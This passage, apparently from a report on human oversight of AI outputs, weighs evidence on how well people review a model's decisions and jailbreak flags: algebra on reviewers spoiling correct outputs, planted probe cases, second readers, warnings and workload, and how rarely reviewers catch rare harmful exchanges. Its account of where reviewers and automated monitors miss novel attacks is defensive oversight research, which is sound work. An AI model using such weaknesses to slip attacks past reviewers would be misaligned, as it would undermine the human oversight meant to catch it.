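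A person who checks a machine's decisions can also make them worse. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the language model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who used conventional resources, but doctors who had access to the model scored only two points higher. They evidently ignored or overruled much of what it got right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better in content-creation tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

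A little algebra shows why. If the machine is right with probability *a*, the pair's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*v*

where *u* is the chance that the person wrongly overrules a correct output and *v* is the chance that the person puts a wrong one right. Suppose a checker puts 30% of wrong outputs right and spoils 2% of correct ones. If the machine is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises to 77.6%. If the machine is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls slightly, to 94.6%, because there are so many more correct outputs to spoil.

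In the cost rule for deciding when to review, this means that the error rate after review, *h*, can exceed the machine's own error rate, *p*. Review then does harm even if it takes no time or money. But a checker who lowers overall accuracy can still be worth having if the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Holding back a correct dose for a second look may delay treatment by ten minutes, while letting a wrong one through may kill the patient.

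### Planted test cases

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell screeners immediately when they spot one. An operator could similarly mix known attacks into a queue of flagged outputs. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether inserted targets help people find real ones, as well as measure their performance.

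Students searched 250 displays for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the displays contained one. They were more likely to find these Ts when 50 planted displays were added, each containing a T and followed by feedback. In a later version with more shapes to search, adding planted displays raised the share of non-planted targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not increase.

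However, the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people were looking for either a T or an O and every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets draw attention to similar-looking shapes rather than making people search more thoroughly. If this carries over to text, planting old jailbreaks will help reviewers recognise them but do little to help them catch new attacks.

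The improvement also requires many planted cases. At the experiment's ratio, a queue of about 5,100 flags would need roughly 1,000 planted cases, which would add 50 hours of reading a day at three minutes each. The benefit may also be no greater than that of other precautions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not make breast screening more sensitive than having two people read each image. Measuring reviewers' performance takes far fewer cases. Evans and colleagues used only 100 in nine months.

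### Second readers and independent judgements

Evidence on second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the unsuccessful study, by Wolfe's group, as one in which the two searchers worked together. A second reviewer, like a second monitor, adds little if both miss the same attacks. Reading separately probably helps keep reviewers' errors unrelated, but people with the same training may still miss the same things.

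For the same reason, a reviewer could record a judgement before seeing the machine's. The students in Hayden and colleagues' study did this, and 26 of them still ended up with less accurate answers. Answering first therefore doesn't prevent the harm, and the study doesn't show whether it reduces it, because no group saw the chatbot's answer first. Recording the first answer also lets the operator compare it with the final one and see how often reviewers changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the machine's.

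### Evidence, warnings and workload

Giving reviewers more to read has not reliably helped them catch errors, and a model's reasoning may make its mistakes more convincing. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered once alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, seeing the reasoning did not reduce the answer's influence on doctors, although the estimates are very imprecise.

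Reviewers need the raw output for some checks, because they can't tell from the machine's summary alone what it left out. But having the raw output doesn't guarantee that they'll examine it. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command itself in front of them, and most of them approved it.

Warnings may direct doctors' attention better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each case, which combined accuracy ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

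The trial tested the note and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the result. The traffic light is also an automated monitor. If all three models miss a new attack, the light will be green, and reviewers may look less closely than they would have without it.

Limiting the number of cases per shift might help, since testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests. But sessions of different lengths may have differed in other ways, and nobody tested the effect of assigning a shorter workload. Testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session, so rest would solve only a small part of the problem. Slowing people down doesn't seem to be enough either, since Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay before each response failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. Letting reviewers reopen a case they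 have just dismissed is easy, and the work on correctable search suggests it would catch some hasty mistakes.

### Reviewers of jailbreak flags

None of these experiments tested people who review jailbreak flags. The participants were doctors, students, paid testers and people searching pictures, and their error rates may not apply to trained staff reading conversations. Reviewing a jailbreak may be harder than reading a mammogram because the person who wrote it may have disguised its purpose, but seeing the account's history may make the task easier.

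The gap matters most for random checks of unflagged traffic, where harmful items are much rarer than in any queue of flagged items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the hypothetical service, only about one in 25,000 unflagged exchanges (0.004%) is harmful, even after the new jailbreak spreads.

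If reviewers recognised only 27% of the harmful exchanges they read, a team reading 5,000 exchanges a day would need about 55 days, instead of 15, for a 95% chance of noticing the jailbreak. The 27% is not an estimate for text, but an operator can measure its own reviewers' rate by planting a few known harmful conversations in the random sample and counting how many they find.
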